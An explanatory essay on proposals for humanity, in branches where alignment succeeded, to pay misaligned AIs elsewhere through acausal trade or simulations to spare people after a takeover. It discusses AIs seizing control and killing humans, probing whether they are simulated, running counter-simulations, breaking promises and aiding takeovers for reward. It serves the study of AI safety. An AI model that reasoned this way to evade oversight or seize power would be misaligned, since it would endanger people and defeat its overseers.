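# Paying misaligned AIs from worlds where alignment succeeded

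## Background: branches, measure and trade without contact

Some writers on the risks of advanced AI have proposed a form of insurance. If humanity builds a very powerful AI that does what people want, humanity should set aside a small part of its resources to reward AIs that took over in histories where the attempt failed, provided those AIs left their makers alive. The reward would be whatever such an AI values, made in the world where humanity succeeded. An AI that had just seized control of Earth and foresaw the reward would then have a selfish reason to leave people alone. No message passes between the two worlds and no one in either world can check on the other, so the case for the arrangement rests on ideas from physics and decision theory.

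A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers wanted. Here the term always refers to an AI that has already taken control of its world. The standard example is the paperclip maximizer, which cares only about the number of paperclips in existence. Nate Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, uses paperclips as a stand-in for whatever arbitrary goal the AI ends up with.

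Such an AI could kill people without malice. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the point, which the economist Bryan Caplan set out on Econlib (2016), human bodies consist of atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving people alive means making fewer paperclips. An AI that kills for this reason would stop if sparing humans (leaving the people of Earth alive and free after the takeover) got it more paperclips than killing them, whereas someone who kills out of hatred may be impossible to bribe.

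### Branches and measure

Writers call the alternative histories branches. In a surviving branch, humanity aligned its AI and controls the future, while in a lost branch, a misaligned AI controls it. "Branch" can mean two different things, which are easy to confuse.

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, every possible result of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. Surviving and lost branches are equally real but differ in weight, which is the square of a quantity called the branch's amplitude. Weights multiply over successive events, so after one event with even odds each branch has half the weight of the original, and after ten such events any particular sequence of results has 1/1024 of it. A branch's measure is its weight in the whole of reality.

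On the one-world reading, only one history happens, and nobody knows in advance which one. A branch is then a possible history, and its measure is the probability a decision-maker assigns to it.

The two readings can give very different numbers. Someone may put the chance of success at 20% because she does not know how hard alignment is. If it is in fact far too hard for this civilization, almost every quantum branch starting from today ends in failure, and her 20% reflects her ignorance rather than the share of branches that succeed. Soares drew this distinction in a forum comment, which Dávid Matolcsi (2024) quotes in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, the fullest statement of the proposal.

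A payment's worth depends on the measure of the branches where it is made. Suppose surviving branches have one fifth of the measure and lost branches have four fifths. To an AI that values paperclips across all of reality, one planet in a lost branch is then worth as much as four in a surviving branch. If the survivors hand over eight planets for each Earth spared, they give 8 × 1/5 = 1.6 and the AI gives up 1 × 4/5 = 0.8. The exchange rate is what the survivors give divided by what the AI gives up, both weighted by measure, so here it is 2. At four planets it would be 1, and the AI would be indifferent.

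### Trade without contact

Nobody can carry the eight planets between branches, so the exchange has to be an acausal trade. Fox, in *Gems from the Wiki*, defines this as a trade in which two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists. *Acausal trade*, a series of introductory forum posts, models this with agents in separate rooms. Each agent exists only with some probability, acts only in its own room, and may accept less of what it wants so that another agent gets more.

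Two agents are in two such rooms. One wants paperclips and the other wants gold obelisks. Each can spend one unit of its resources on something the other values at three units. If both give, each comes out 2 ahead; if both keep their unit, each gets 0; if only one gives, the giver loses 1 and the other gains 3. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent saves one unit by keeping, whatever the other does, so two agents who reason this way both end up with 0.

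Now suppose each agent predicts the other, is right with probability *p*, and gives only if it predicts a gift. The paperclipper can expect 3*p* − 1 if it gives and 3(1 − *p*) if it keeps, because the other will sometimes give by mistake. Giving is better when *p* is above 2/3. In general, if the giver loses *c* and the recipient gains *b*, the prediction has to be right with probability above 1/2 + *c*/(2*b*). When *c* is small compared with *b*, a predictor slightly better than chance is enough.

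However, the prediction must depend on what the other agent would really do. In *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, someone leaves an apple in a certain place because he thinks a distant stranger, expecting the apple, will make a donation. If the stranger would donate regardless, there is no point in leaving the apple. Soares makes the same point using a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. An agent alone in the universe with that rock should defect against it, since the rock will "cooperate" whatever the agent does. So survivors who would reward every misaligned AI, including those that killed everyone, would give no AI a reason to spare anyone.

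A mathematical example shows that trade of this kind is at least coherent. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code and searches, up to some limit, for a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) considers two FairBots that run on separate computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. Neither answer causes the other, but it is logically impossible for one FairBot to cooperate while the other defects, so neither choice is independent of the other. FairBots can read each other's code, whereas the survivors have no copy of the AI that won in another branch, and that AI has to guess what they are like.

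### What the decision theories recommend

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses by what its act causes. It keeps its unit in the example above, because giving causes nothing good in its own room. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) concludes more generally that causal agents will not cooperate with anyone they cannot interact with. But it adds that a common ancestor of the separated agents would want all of them to cooperate, and that people who can bind themselves in advance may reach the same result. People alive before the outcome is settled are in roughly the ancestor's position, because they do not know which branch their children will live in.

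Other decision theories consider more than what an action causes. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) describes two AIs with identical source code that cannot affect one another. Each AI's choice is strong evidence of the other's, and under evidential decision theory each should take that evidence into account. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should instead follow the policy that would have looked best before it learned which situation it is in. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, is closely related to UDT.

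A thought experiment called counterfactual mugging illustrates what UDT recommends. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the player for $100. On heads, it gives the player $10,000, but only if it predicted that he would have paid on tails. Suppose the coin lands tails. A CDT player keeps his money because paying now would only cause a loss. A UDT player pays because, before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

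Both parties to the proposed trade are in the position of that player. The survivors already know that they won, and the AI in the lost branch already knows that it won there. Each has to honour a policy that made sense only before the result was known. If there is only one world, this is even stranger, because the survivors would be paying for the sake of people who never existed. If many-worlds is right, those people are real, and someone who finds UDT's answer to the coin problem absurd could still want to save them.

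Agents of the UDT family are not necessarily friendly. In a parable by Soares, a stranger decides whether to put $1 million in a box without making any prediction, then offers an agent that box and a second one containing $1,000. The agent takes both boxes. It would have left the $1,000 behind only if the stranger's decision had depended on a prediction of its choice.

It is an open question whether a powerful AI would reason in the UDT way. Anthony DiGiovanni, in a comment under *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, points out that a CDT agent has good reason to make commitments when they causally influence others' predictions, but that this gives it no reason to pay in a one-shot counterfactual mugging. He expects selection to work against agents that pay when doing so is materially costly. Philosophers also dispute the theory. In *On Functional Decision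 Theory*, a referee of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper explains why their account has found little support in academic philosophy and argues that it is wrong. Matolcsi's version depends less on the theory because the survivors run simulations, and an AI that may be inside one can cause its own reward.

### Linear and diminishing returns

A trade also has to benefit both sides, and here it can because they value resources differently. An agent with linear returns values each additional planet as much as the last, while an agent with diminishing returns values each one less than the last. Offered $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, the linear agent takes the gamble, which is worth $50 on average. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns, and its running example gives wealth of *w* dollars a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01*w*). Under that formula, the certain $40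 has a utility of 0.33 and the gamble 0.32, so the agent takes the $40.

Suppose the survivors who pay eight planets for one Earth own a million planets. If humans have linear returns, they lose 1.6 and gain 0.8, weighted by measure, and they would lose overall with any payment that a linear AI would accept. But if *n* planets are worth √*n* to them, dropping from 1,000,000 planets to 999,992 loses them 0.004, while the people of the lost branch go from no planet to one, a gain of 1. Weighted by measure, the loss is 0.0008 and the gain is 0.8, a thousand times as much.

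The square root is only an illustration, but the proposal can attract only people whose values have similar diminishing returns. Matolcsi concedes that it is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of wellbeing and counts each planet alike. He wants it because he does not want his friends and their children to die. The AI may have diminishing returns as well. Soares allows that an AI whose real aim is something like defending its own reward signal would get little from its last star system, and such an AI would accept less in a trade.

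### Payments at home, and kindness

A separate literature covers paying AIs inside one's own world. *Risk-Averse AIs* is about AIs that have not rebelled, work for a company, and might prefer a wage to a gamble. If an AI with linear returns thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, its makers would have to offer it more than half the universe. For an AI with the utility function above, about $394 would be enough, even if it thought there was only a 51% chance that humans would keep their word.

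The scheme works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win, and the paper accepts that AIs nearly certain of success would rebel. In a lost branch, the AI has already won and nobody in its own world has anything left to offer it, so the payer has to be in another branch. This makes the offer much harder to believe, because the survivors there cannot show the AI anything, whereas a company can build up a record of wages paid for the AI to inspect.

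The trade is also different from hoping that the AI will turn out slightly kind. Soares reports that when he argued against the trade, a couple of people fell back on the idea that training might leave an AI with some respect for the wishes of others. He considers this a false hope and thinks such respect would be about as hard to instill as alignment itself. Kindness would protect people even if there were no surviving branches, whereas the trade is meant to work on an AI with no kindness, so an argument against one doesn't refute the other.

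### How the idea developed

The earliest version Matolcsi knows of is in a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson to the SL4 mailing list. Nelson imagined a rogue AI in 2040 that wants to carry out a calculation to 400 decimal places and is about to turn the Earth into computing hardware to do it. He proposed publicly promising that, if a friendly AI came first, he would have it create a copy of the rogue AI, with the same beliefs and observations, and run the copy until it decided whether to attack mankind. He would unplug the copy if it attacked and let it finish its calculation if it reformed. The real rogue AI, having read the promise, could not tell whether it was the copy.

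That December, on the blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson listed ways an AI might be "deterrence-proof". For example, it might destroy the world before considering simulations, or its makers might have programmed in the axiom that its world is real. He thought deterrence had a small chance of success but was worth pursuing given the stakes. He had also found a human precedent in a 2004 paper by the philosopher Adam Elga, in which Dr. Evil must consider whether he is himself or a duplicate facing torture. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should let himself be deterred, though he was not entirely comfortable with this.

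Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture". According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide, the discussion is in a box in the chapter on control, among the methods for limiting what an AI can do. The guide describes an AI that thinks it may be in a simulation and so tries to behave as the simulators would reward. John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, lists an AI's doubt about whether it is in a simulation among the things that could disrupt a more ordinary system of rewards.

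Soares's 2022 essay responded to a tweet suggesting that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. He argued that it would do so only if someone paid it, and he argued against several schemes for tricking or threatening it with simulations. Payment by branches where humanity survived came up only in the comments, where, on Matolcsi's account, Soares raised objections but reluctantly agreed that it might work. Matolcsi's 2024 post takes up that version. He did not claim that the parts were original, but he was frustrated that nobody had written up the whole idea. Most of the later debate took place in the long comment thread under his post.

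## The offer to the AI and why it might accept

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* proposes a plan for the far future of a branch where humanity has survived and controls a large part of the universe. Humanity would use a small share of its resources to simulate many societies that are about to build their first very powerful AI. In some of these simulations, a misaligned AI would take over, and the humans running them would watch what it does next.

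A simulation only has to fool an AI that is just capable enough to seize its world and has not had time to build far more capable successors. Matolcsi expects computer simulations to be good enough. If they are not, the survivors could let life evolve on real planets, under a sky of artificial stars, until it produces an AI, and watch through tiny robots.

### The terms

After taking over, the AI has to stabilise the world, prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It then has to rewrite its code so that it will never harm them. Under the new code, people must be able to live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and the AI may interfere only as much as needed to stop them from wiping themselves out with new technology.

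The AI has to rewrite its code early, before it is intelligent or well informed enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. It also must not investigate that question first, for example by building much smarter successors, colonising space on a large scale or running computations that would strain the simulators' hardware. Otherwise it could wait until it knew where it was, then behave well in the simulations and kill everyone in the real world. After the rewrite, it is free to conquer the rest of the universe. The more territory it gains, the less plausible it will find it that someone is simulating it all, but by then its code will no longer let it harm the people on Earth.

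A commitment like this may be hard to make, because an AI that wants to keep its future goals fixed faces a version of the alignment problem. Matolcsi would give it as much time as it needs. He thinks it would lose little by waiting, since a sensible AI would want to solve that problem anyway before building smarter successors.

If their own AI confirms that the commitment will hold, the survivors reveal themselves to the simulated AI and give it ten planets outside the simulation. It may do what it likes with them except torture sentient beings. If it harms people or starts testing whether its world is real, the survivors stop it and at best give it a server to run on.

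Matolcsi also roughly outlines how the payment would depend on the AI's actions. The AI would get the ten planets for leaving everyone alone, and proportionally less the more people it killed while taking over. He would still give two planets to an AI that permanently left some human population alive and free, or to one that killed everyone physically but ran conscious copies of them on computers. An AI that also improved the Earth, in ways he approved of and its inhabitants did not much mind, could get another ten.

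The offer mainly protects people who are still alive once the AI has won, and the deductions would do little to prevent violence during the takeover. An AI racing against humans and other AIs stands to win a universe, so it would give up several planets for a slightly better chance of winning. According to Matolcsi, it might well drop nuclear weapons on the United States, though it would have no reason to drop them on Papua New Guinea.

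Matolcsi adjusts the terms for AIs with other goals. If an AI wants something the survivors could not decently give it, they would look for a substitute. An AI that loved hunting foxes might get thirty planets instead of ten, stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing. He would ask much more of an AI that wants only to survive or to finish some limited task. It would have to build a successor aligned with humanity and hand over power, in return for guaranteed survival. If it only spared people, its chance of survival would be 50%, and if it harmed them needlessly, at most 25%. He later accepted that this more ambitious version would probably fail, because other simulators could make the same demands of the same AI.

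The offer must not be a threat, because he thinks it is wrong to wreck what another agent values and because a clever AI might refuse on principle to give in to one. Even an AI that turns down the deal therefore keeps its server. The survivors also need some way to predict what an AI would do, so that they can reward only the AIs that would spare people.

An AI that has taken over has to work out for itself that the offer exists, partly from what people wrote before the takeover. Matolcsi says he published his post mainly to help with this. An AI that reads it learns that some people wanted to make the offer while they were still unsure whether alignment would succeed, and it can infer that people in more successful civilizations wanted to as well.

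### The acceptance condition

Suppose an AI has linear returns and cares about paperclips in every branch. Let *S* be the measure of the surviving branches and *L* the measure of the lost ones. To spare humans, the AI must give up a fraction *c* of its universe. The survivors use a fraction *f* of theirs to make paperclips if and only if the AI spares humans. Assume all the universes are the same size.

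An AI that kills everyone keeps all of its universe in the lost branches and gets nothing elsewhere, so its total is *L*. An AI that spares people has *L*(1 − *c*) in the lost branches and *Sf* in the surviving ones. The second total is larger when

*S* × *f* > *L* × *c*.

The measure of the surviving branches times the fraction they pay must exceed the measure of the lost branches times the fraction the AI gives up by sparing humanity. Equivalently, the exchange rate must be above 1.

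The argument so far assumes that every misaligned AI wants paperclips. Soares objected that misaligned AIs would want many different things, and that the survivors would struggle to guess which of them had killed people in other branches. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely goals. The survivors have to divide their payment among them, so the paperclip maximizer gets only *f*/100. But paperclip maximizers also control only a hundredth of the lost branches, so they give up only *L*/100 × *c*. The factor of 100 cancels, and the condition is the same as before. Matolcsi makes this argument in a footnote, where he says he is somewhat worried that it is wrong. It requires the survivors to divide their payment roughly in proportion to how often each goal occurs among AIs that take over, which he thinks they could do by simulating how such AIs come about.

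The clearest worked example comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the proposal with Soares in the thread under Matolcsi's post. He gives surviving and lost branches equal measure. Sparing people costs the AI less than 1/100 million of its universe, a figure that depends mostly on how much they delay its expansion, and the survivors pay 1/million of theirs. An AI that kills everyone ends up with exactly 1 universe. An AI that spares them ends up with at least

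1 − 0.00000001 + 0.000001 = 1.00000099 universes.

Greenblatt set a generous exchange rate of 100 so that nobody would argue about whether the payment was large enough, but he thought the survivors could probably pay much less.

A gain of one part in a million amounts to thousands of galaxies, and an agent with linear returns values these as much as the same number of galaxies anywhere else. The survivors' predictions would not have to be very accurate. By the formula for gifts between separate rooms, if the AI gives up one unit to gain a hundred, the gift is worth making when the prediction is right more than 50.5% of the time.

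Ten planets, however, would be far too little in this example. They would be enough only if the AI had to give up a single planet to spare people. Matolcsi says that he made the number up and that the survivors would set the real one once they knew how much the AI would lose by sparing people. Greenblatt, who agrees with most of the post, expects the scheme to fail as written because the payment is too small, and suggests a total of about 1/10 million of the survivors' resources.

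### What humans get out of it

People who value every planet equally lose on any deal that an AI with linear values would accept, and delay makes their loss much larger. People in worlds where alignment failed receive only part of what the AI gives up, because nobody on Earth gets the galaxies it loses through delay. In Greenblatt's example, humanity gives up thousands of galaxies in exchange for one planet.

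Soares would put the loss higher still. He guesses that one big universe has more than twice the value of two small ones, because people who share a universe can do more together than people in separate ones. On that view, taking some of a surviving branch's resources would reduce its value by a larger fraction than the fraction taken.

That leaves only people with diminishing returns. In Greenblatt's example, they have to decide whether to give up a millionth of everything humanity owns to save one inhabited Earth. Someone could agree to this and still believe that losing the rest of the universe to an AI would be a catastrophe. Matolcsi believes that, and he warns against relying on the offer instead of preventing a takeover.

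### What Soares refuted and what he conceded

Many of the schemes that Soares criticized in his 2022 essay fail the acceptance condition. Some people had hoped that an AI would hand over half of its universe, which makes *c* 1/2. At equal measure, the survivors would then have to give up more than half of their own universe in return, so they would gain nothing from the trade.

In other schemes, the AI gives people some of its universe, and they use part of it to run simulations and reward the AI. If the AI hands over a fraction *h* and the people return *r*, it ends up with 1 − *h* + *r*. This is never more than 1, because they cannot return more than they received, and the AI breaks even only if they return everything. Matolcsi agrees with both arguments. His version avoids the first by asking for very little and the second by rewarding the AI with resources from branches it never controlled.

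Soares also argued that humans with present-day technology could not build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence. That is true, but the simulators in Matolcsi's plan are distant descendants of people who succeeded at alignment, and they have an aligned superintelligence to help them.

Soares also argued that even an AI willing to give people something nice would have to know what they really want, and nobody knows how to specify that. Matolcsi replies that he wants the AI to leave people alone, not to create the best possible future. An AI that can predict which answers will earn approval in training should also be able to predict what simulators who want this would reward. That prediction would be harder because the AI has never met the simulators, but a rough guess would be enough.

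Matolcsi regards a brief argument by Soares as the closest thing to an objection to his plan. Soares accepts that some copies of any agent are in simulations, but sees no particular reason to expect the simulators to reward a paperclip maximizer for being nice to humans. Matolcsi thinks there is a reason, because someone who simulates Earth just as it builds its first powerful AI is quite likely to be descended from Earth. He adds that a human civilization has at least as much interest in that period as a misaligned AI does. This makes human simulators a plausible guess, though the AI cannot infer from it how many other simulators there are.

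When Soares first replied to the post in 2024, he thought it asked the AI to give up the universe in front of it for a small reward elsewhere. Greenblatt pointed out that the AI would keep everything except about one planet's worth of resources. Soares then added a correction to his comment, saying that this made the deal worthwhile. He later conceded more generally that if humanity survives in 1/*X* of reality and offers 1/*Y* of its universe, the offer is worth more than nothing as long as 1/(*X* × *Y*) is greater than the share of its own universe the AI would use to preserve people. This is the same acceptance condition, applied to the case where the lost branches make up nearly all of reality. He still doubted that *X* is small enough for the offer to matter, and he expected other parties to make better offers.

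### Whether the simulations add anything

Matolcsi's argument estimates the AI's chance of being in a simulation by counting simulated and real takeovers. Suppose that half of all civilizations align their AI, and that each of these runs two simulations of a takeover. Out of 100 civilizations, 50 lose control to a real AI and the other 50 run a total of 100 simulations. An AI that has just taken over and knows only these facts should conclude that it is twice as likely to be in a simulation as in the real world. If sparing people earns it ten planets in a simulation and means giving up one in reality, it can expect to gain 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 1, or about 6.3 planets. Its expected gain would be positive as long as the probability of being in a simulation was above 1/11.

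Soares replied with a more extreme case. Suppose humanity survives in one branch out of a billion, and in that branch it simulates the AI a trillion times. By Matolcsi's method of counting, there are a thousand simulated AIs for every real one, so the AI should be almost sure that it is simulated. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the whole of reality can ignore how many copies of it there are and compare how many paperclips each of its two policies produces. Seizing the universe in front of it yields a universe of paperclips in nearly every branch. The simulators together own only a billionth of reality, so even if they gave the AI everything, that would not make up for the loss.

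Soares constructed the example for an AI that has to give up its universe. He withdrew that part, but his point about the trillion simulations still holds. The acceptance condition depends on the measure of each kind of branch, the payment and what the AI gives up, but not on the number of copies. Greenblatt agrees that for an AI with linear returns and a sensible decision theory, the survivors only need to predict it accurately and pay enough in total. If they could predict it without creating a conscious AI each time, they would also avoid some ethical problems. Another commenter called the simulations a distraction and thought the post should have ended before most of the details about them.

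Matolcsi accepts this for AIs that maximise expected value. Suppose that surviving and lost branches have equal measure and the survivors have ten million planets to spend. If they run one simulation, an AI that spares people has a 50% chance of being in it and gaining ten million planets, and a 50% chance of losing one planet. If they run a million simulations and pay ten planets in each, the AI is almost certain to gain ten planets and has about a one-in-a-million chance of losing one. Either way, the expected gain from sparing people is about ten million times the expected loss.

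He keeps the simulations because he does not expect every AI to reason like this. He tells the other commenters that they "all seem weirdly overconfident" that the first AI to take over will follow UDT. It might well follow CDT, in which case it will respond to the offer only if it thinks it may be in a simulation. One simulation is enough to raise that doubt, but running a million helps with an AI that considers probability as well as expected value. An AI with steeply diminishing returns would much prefer near-certainty of ten planets to an even chance of ten million, and so would an AI that acts on whatever it believes is most probable.

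Others in the thread doubted that such AIs would help much. One commenter denied that CDT is common even among humans, pointing to how people respond to threats. Greenblatt expects an AI so easily moved by simulations to lose everything to other simulators, and humanity would then have to bargain with them. Matolcsi replies that such an AI may eventually make many bad deals, but it could well think of human simulators first. By the time it considered the others, its early self-modification would already bind it to leave people alone.

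Soares made the more basic objection that the plan amounts to a threat to AIs that value their own experiences and count each copy separately. Most of their copies would exist only because someone wanted to influence them, and these AIs would do better if they were known to ignore such plans. He added that if the plan requires an AI that makes a particular kind of mistake, someone has to ensure that it does, which may be about as hard as aligning it.

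That would be a good argument against relying on such an AI, but Matolcsi wants to reach as many kinds of AI as possible with few extra resources. He thinks the simulations would take few resources compared with the payments, and spreading the same payment over more simulations takes almost no extra resources. If the first AI to take over follows UDT, the survivors have wasted some computing power.

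### Counter-simulations

A commenter in the same thread pointed out that the AI can run simulations too. After wiping out humanity, it could simulate many young AIs on the verge of taking over, in just enough detail to fool them. A young AI would then have to consider that its simulator might be a misaligned AI with no interest in protecting humans.

The AI would have a large advantage in such a contest because it controls more of reality. Suppose humanity has a small chance *p* of winning, and the survivors run *s* simulations whenever they win. Weighted by measure, that is *ps* simulations. For its younger self to give human simulators a probability of only *p*′, the AI needs to run about *ps*/*p*′ simulations. If humanity has a 1% chance of winning and the survivors run a million simulations, the AI could lower the probability to about 10% by running 100,000, a tenth as many as the humans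 run.

Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to pay the simulated AIs, which would take more resources than running the simulations. A young AI that cares only about real planets gets nothing in a counter-simulation without payment, whether it spares people or kills them, so that possibility doesn't affect its decision, however likely it is. Its decision depends on the chance that it is in the real world, where sparing people leaves it with less, and the chance that it is in a human simulation, where sparing people earns it a reward. To change the result, the victorious AI would have to reward its simulated counterparts for killing everyone, and offer more than the survivors do. Matolcsi doubts that an AI with linear returns would spend that much on the fate of one planet. Unpaid counter-simulations could still work on an AI that considers only which situation it is most likely in,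 and he proposes running so many simulations partly to influence AIs of this kind.

The commenter did not really expect a contest like this, and compared the situation to Alice and Bob being about to fight over a pie. If Alice would almost certainly win, they might agree to give Bob a slice roughly proportional to his chance of winning. The commenter argued that simulations would not make the slice any bigger, and that humanity's slice might sustain it on Earth for a billion years or for only one. Greenblatt replied that even a very small chance of winning could be enough, because people need so little to stay alive.

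An AI that wants only to survive could also use counter-simulations for its own benefit. It could conquer the universe, run many simulations of its own youth and let every copy live forever, so that its younger self has a good chance of surviving even if it defies humans. Matolcsi admits he does not know how to reason about this. He thinks sparing people would still be worthwhile for such an AI, since it would take few of its resources and would improve its chances if the simulators are human.

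### Whether an AI could tell

All of this assumes the AI cannot recognise a simulation. Matolcsi thinks it would find this very hard, because the simulators control what it perceives and could even interfere with its thinking, and because it cannot know what kinds of computer exist outside the simulation. He has doubts about the ethics of interfering with its thinking.

His ethics leave one gap, because he would not create any being that could never become glad to exist. An AI that was always miserable, and knew that people like him would run the simulations, could infer that its world was real and that it was free to kill everyone. He accepts this risk because he considers the principle more important and thinks such an AI is unlikely.

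Soares argued that the AI could use statistical reasoning to rule out being in a simulation. The survivors do not know exactly which AIs took over in other branches, so they have to choose which ones to simulate from an enormous range of possible AIs. Any particular AI is very unlikely to be among those they choose. Soares concluded that the AI should be confident it is not in a simulation, unless the survivors can run an astronomical number of them.

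Matolcsi replied that the AI knows just as little about which AIs physics produces. Every detail it notices, such as the name of its developer's CEO, is as surprising in a real world as in a simulated one, so it can't use these details to tell whether it is simulated. He gave the example of a real AI that wants paperclips and a simulated AI that wants corkscrews, whose worlds also differ in many other ways. God tells both that they are the only AIs in existence, that one is simulated, and that only the simulated one will receive ten planets for giving one up. Neither can tell which it is, so both should give up the planet. The survivors have then influenced a real AI without simulating it or anything much like it.

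Soares was not persuaded, and said that God's announcement hid the difficulty. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on what independent judges would decide. They moved to a private document to agree on terms, where Soares changed his mind before any judge was involved. He accepted that misaligned AIs should take the deal as long as the simulations are convincing and the simulated AIs' goals do not differ predictably from those of real ones. He still saw no point in the simulators hiding, because those who meet an AI in their own universe could introduce themselves and trade with it for its creators.

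Timing is also a problem, because sparing people requires the AI to give up the most during and just after the takeover, when it may not yet be good at predicting what distant survivors would do. Greenblatt thinks an ordinary acausal trade could fail for this reason. If the survivors know that the AI's early behaviour does not depend on what they do, they have no reason to reward it. The version of the offer based on prediction therefore needs an AI that understands the survivors well, whereas the simulation version works best on one that still knows too little to tell whether it is in a simulation.

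A young AI might also dismiss the argument. Matolcsi lists this among the ways his plan could fail, and imagines an AI that refuses to give up a real planet for the sake of simulators it has never seen. He suspects that such an unreflective AI would have trouble taking over the world. But some politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously, and an AI could be like them. Another commenter suggested that humans are confused about this kind of probability and have no grounds for expecting an AI to share their confusion.

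### AIs that seek reward

One type of AI that might be easier to influence is a reward-seeker, which behaves as its training encourages because it wants the reward itself. In February 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, which considers whether such an AI would care about rewards from far outside its training. For example, developers might tell it that a future superintelligence will judge its actions and reward it. The post also covers "anthropic capture", Bostrom's name for the idea behind Matolcsi's plan, in which people commit to simulating reward-seekers to influence them. An AI might behave very differently if it cares that it could be in a simulation of its current situation.

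Reward-seekers resemble the AIs for which Matolcsi reserves his simulations, since they may care more about who is about to reward them than about how many paperclips exist in all of reality. However, anyone can try to influence them in this way. Redwood Research mentions that AIs as well as people might make such commitments, and that an AI expecting a superintelligence to reward it might try to align that superintelligence with its own goals. *Fitness-Seekers*, which Redwood Research published a month earlier, adds a speculative case in which an AI expects future AIs to take over and reward those that helped them. That AI would then have a reason to assist a takeover it did not otherwise want.

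Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, propose a way to measure how far current models seek reward by giving them contrasting beliefs. They start from the problem that a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. For example, one game-playing agent seemed to have learned to collect a coin but had only learned to run to the right, where the coin always was. This measurement could help show whether a model wants an immediate reward. Matolcsi's offer requires a more unusual AI, one that will give up part of a universe it already controls for a reward from people it has never met.

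## What it costs an AI to leave humans alive

The acceptance condition depends on *c*, the fraction of its universe that an AI gives up to spare people. Guesses at that fraction range from about one part in a trillion to a substantial part of the future, largely because people have different losses in mind. An AI that leaves Earth alone gives up Earth's matter and the sunlight that falls on it. It may also delay its expansion into space. Until its control is secure, the people it spares might help a rival overthrow it. And if it avoids killing people during the takeover, it may have to use a plan that is less likely to work. These last two risks can be vastly larger than the first two losses, and they are harder to estimate.

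### Matter and sunlight

Earth is worth almost nothing to an AI that can reach other galaxies. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth now at close to the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies, which contain at least 10²¹ stars. Those stars have on average half the mass of the Sun, and Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so Earth's mass is less than one part in 10²⁶ of theirs. Earth's sunlight is an even smaller share of the available power. By Ord's figures, Earth receives 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, while a civilization that filled the reachable universe would have 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts.

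The comparison is less lopsided for an AI that has only the solar system so far. Such an AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson shell, an array of solar collectors, and it would have to leave a gap to let sunlight reach Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky put the loss at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, which is the area of Earth's disc divided by the surface area of a sphere with the radius of Earth's orbit.

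Yudkowsky was answering people who want faster AI development and argue that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compared the gap in the shell to $77 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault can afford to give a stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will. An AI that leaves a gap has slightly less energy for everything else it wants, so it will close the gap unless it has some reason to favour Earth.

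Yudkowsky doubted that people on Earth could offer the AI enough in trade to make it leave them their sunlight. Even if the billionaire Bernard Arnault would get more than $77 worth of enjoyment from a cookie, he won't pay $77 for it when he can buy one for less elsewhere. The AI could probably also produce more with Earth's sunlight than people could. Similarly, horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but their owners sometimes did better by sending them to the glue factory than by feeding them.

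Some people hope for an AI that is easily satisfied and stops at a few gigawatts of power. Yudkowsky replies that a company whose AI stopped there would call it a failure and build another one. He adds that a lazy AI might well build a successor that isn't lazy, if that took the least effort.

This is a good argument against expecting an AI to spare Earth merely because Earth is small, but it applies only to an AI with no reason to spare it. Yudkowsky himself points out that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie if he wanted to. The survivors' payment would give the AI a reason, and the size of the cost would then matter because it determines how much the survivors have to pay.

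*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument about deals that people make with an AI before it becomes powerful. A superintelligence would not give up even a few resources to keep a promise to people who can no longer do anything for it. Such deals could work only if people could tell from examining a young AI whether it would keep its word later, which nobody can do yet. The survivors would be better able to judge this, since they would have an aligned superintelligence to help them predict other AIs.

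The gap in the shell may understate what an AI would lose by preserving daylight. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and an AI needs that mass to make computers. An AI that wanted to dismantle the Sun would have to give up the whole star, though that is still at most one star in 10²¹. People could also live without natural daylight. According to Yudkowsky, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone could live on 800 gigawatts, which is about four millionths of the sunlight that Earth receives.

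### Delay

The fastest way to start expanding into space might be to turn the whole Earth into probe factories, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that keeps Earth habitable has to build its first probes more slowly or somewhere else. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi accepts that the AI could lose far more than a planet through this delay, and he uses Ord's figures to estimate how much.

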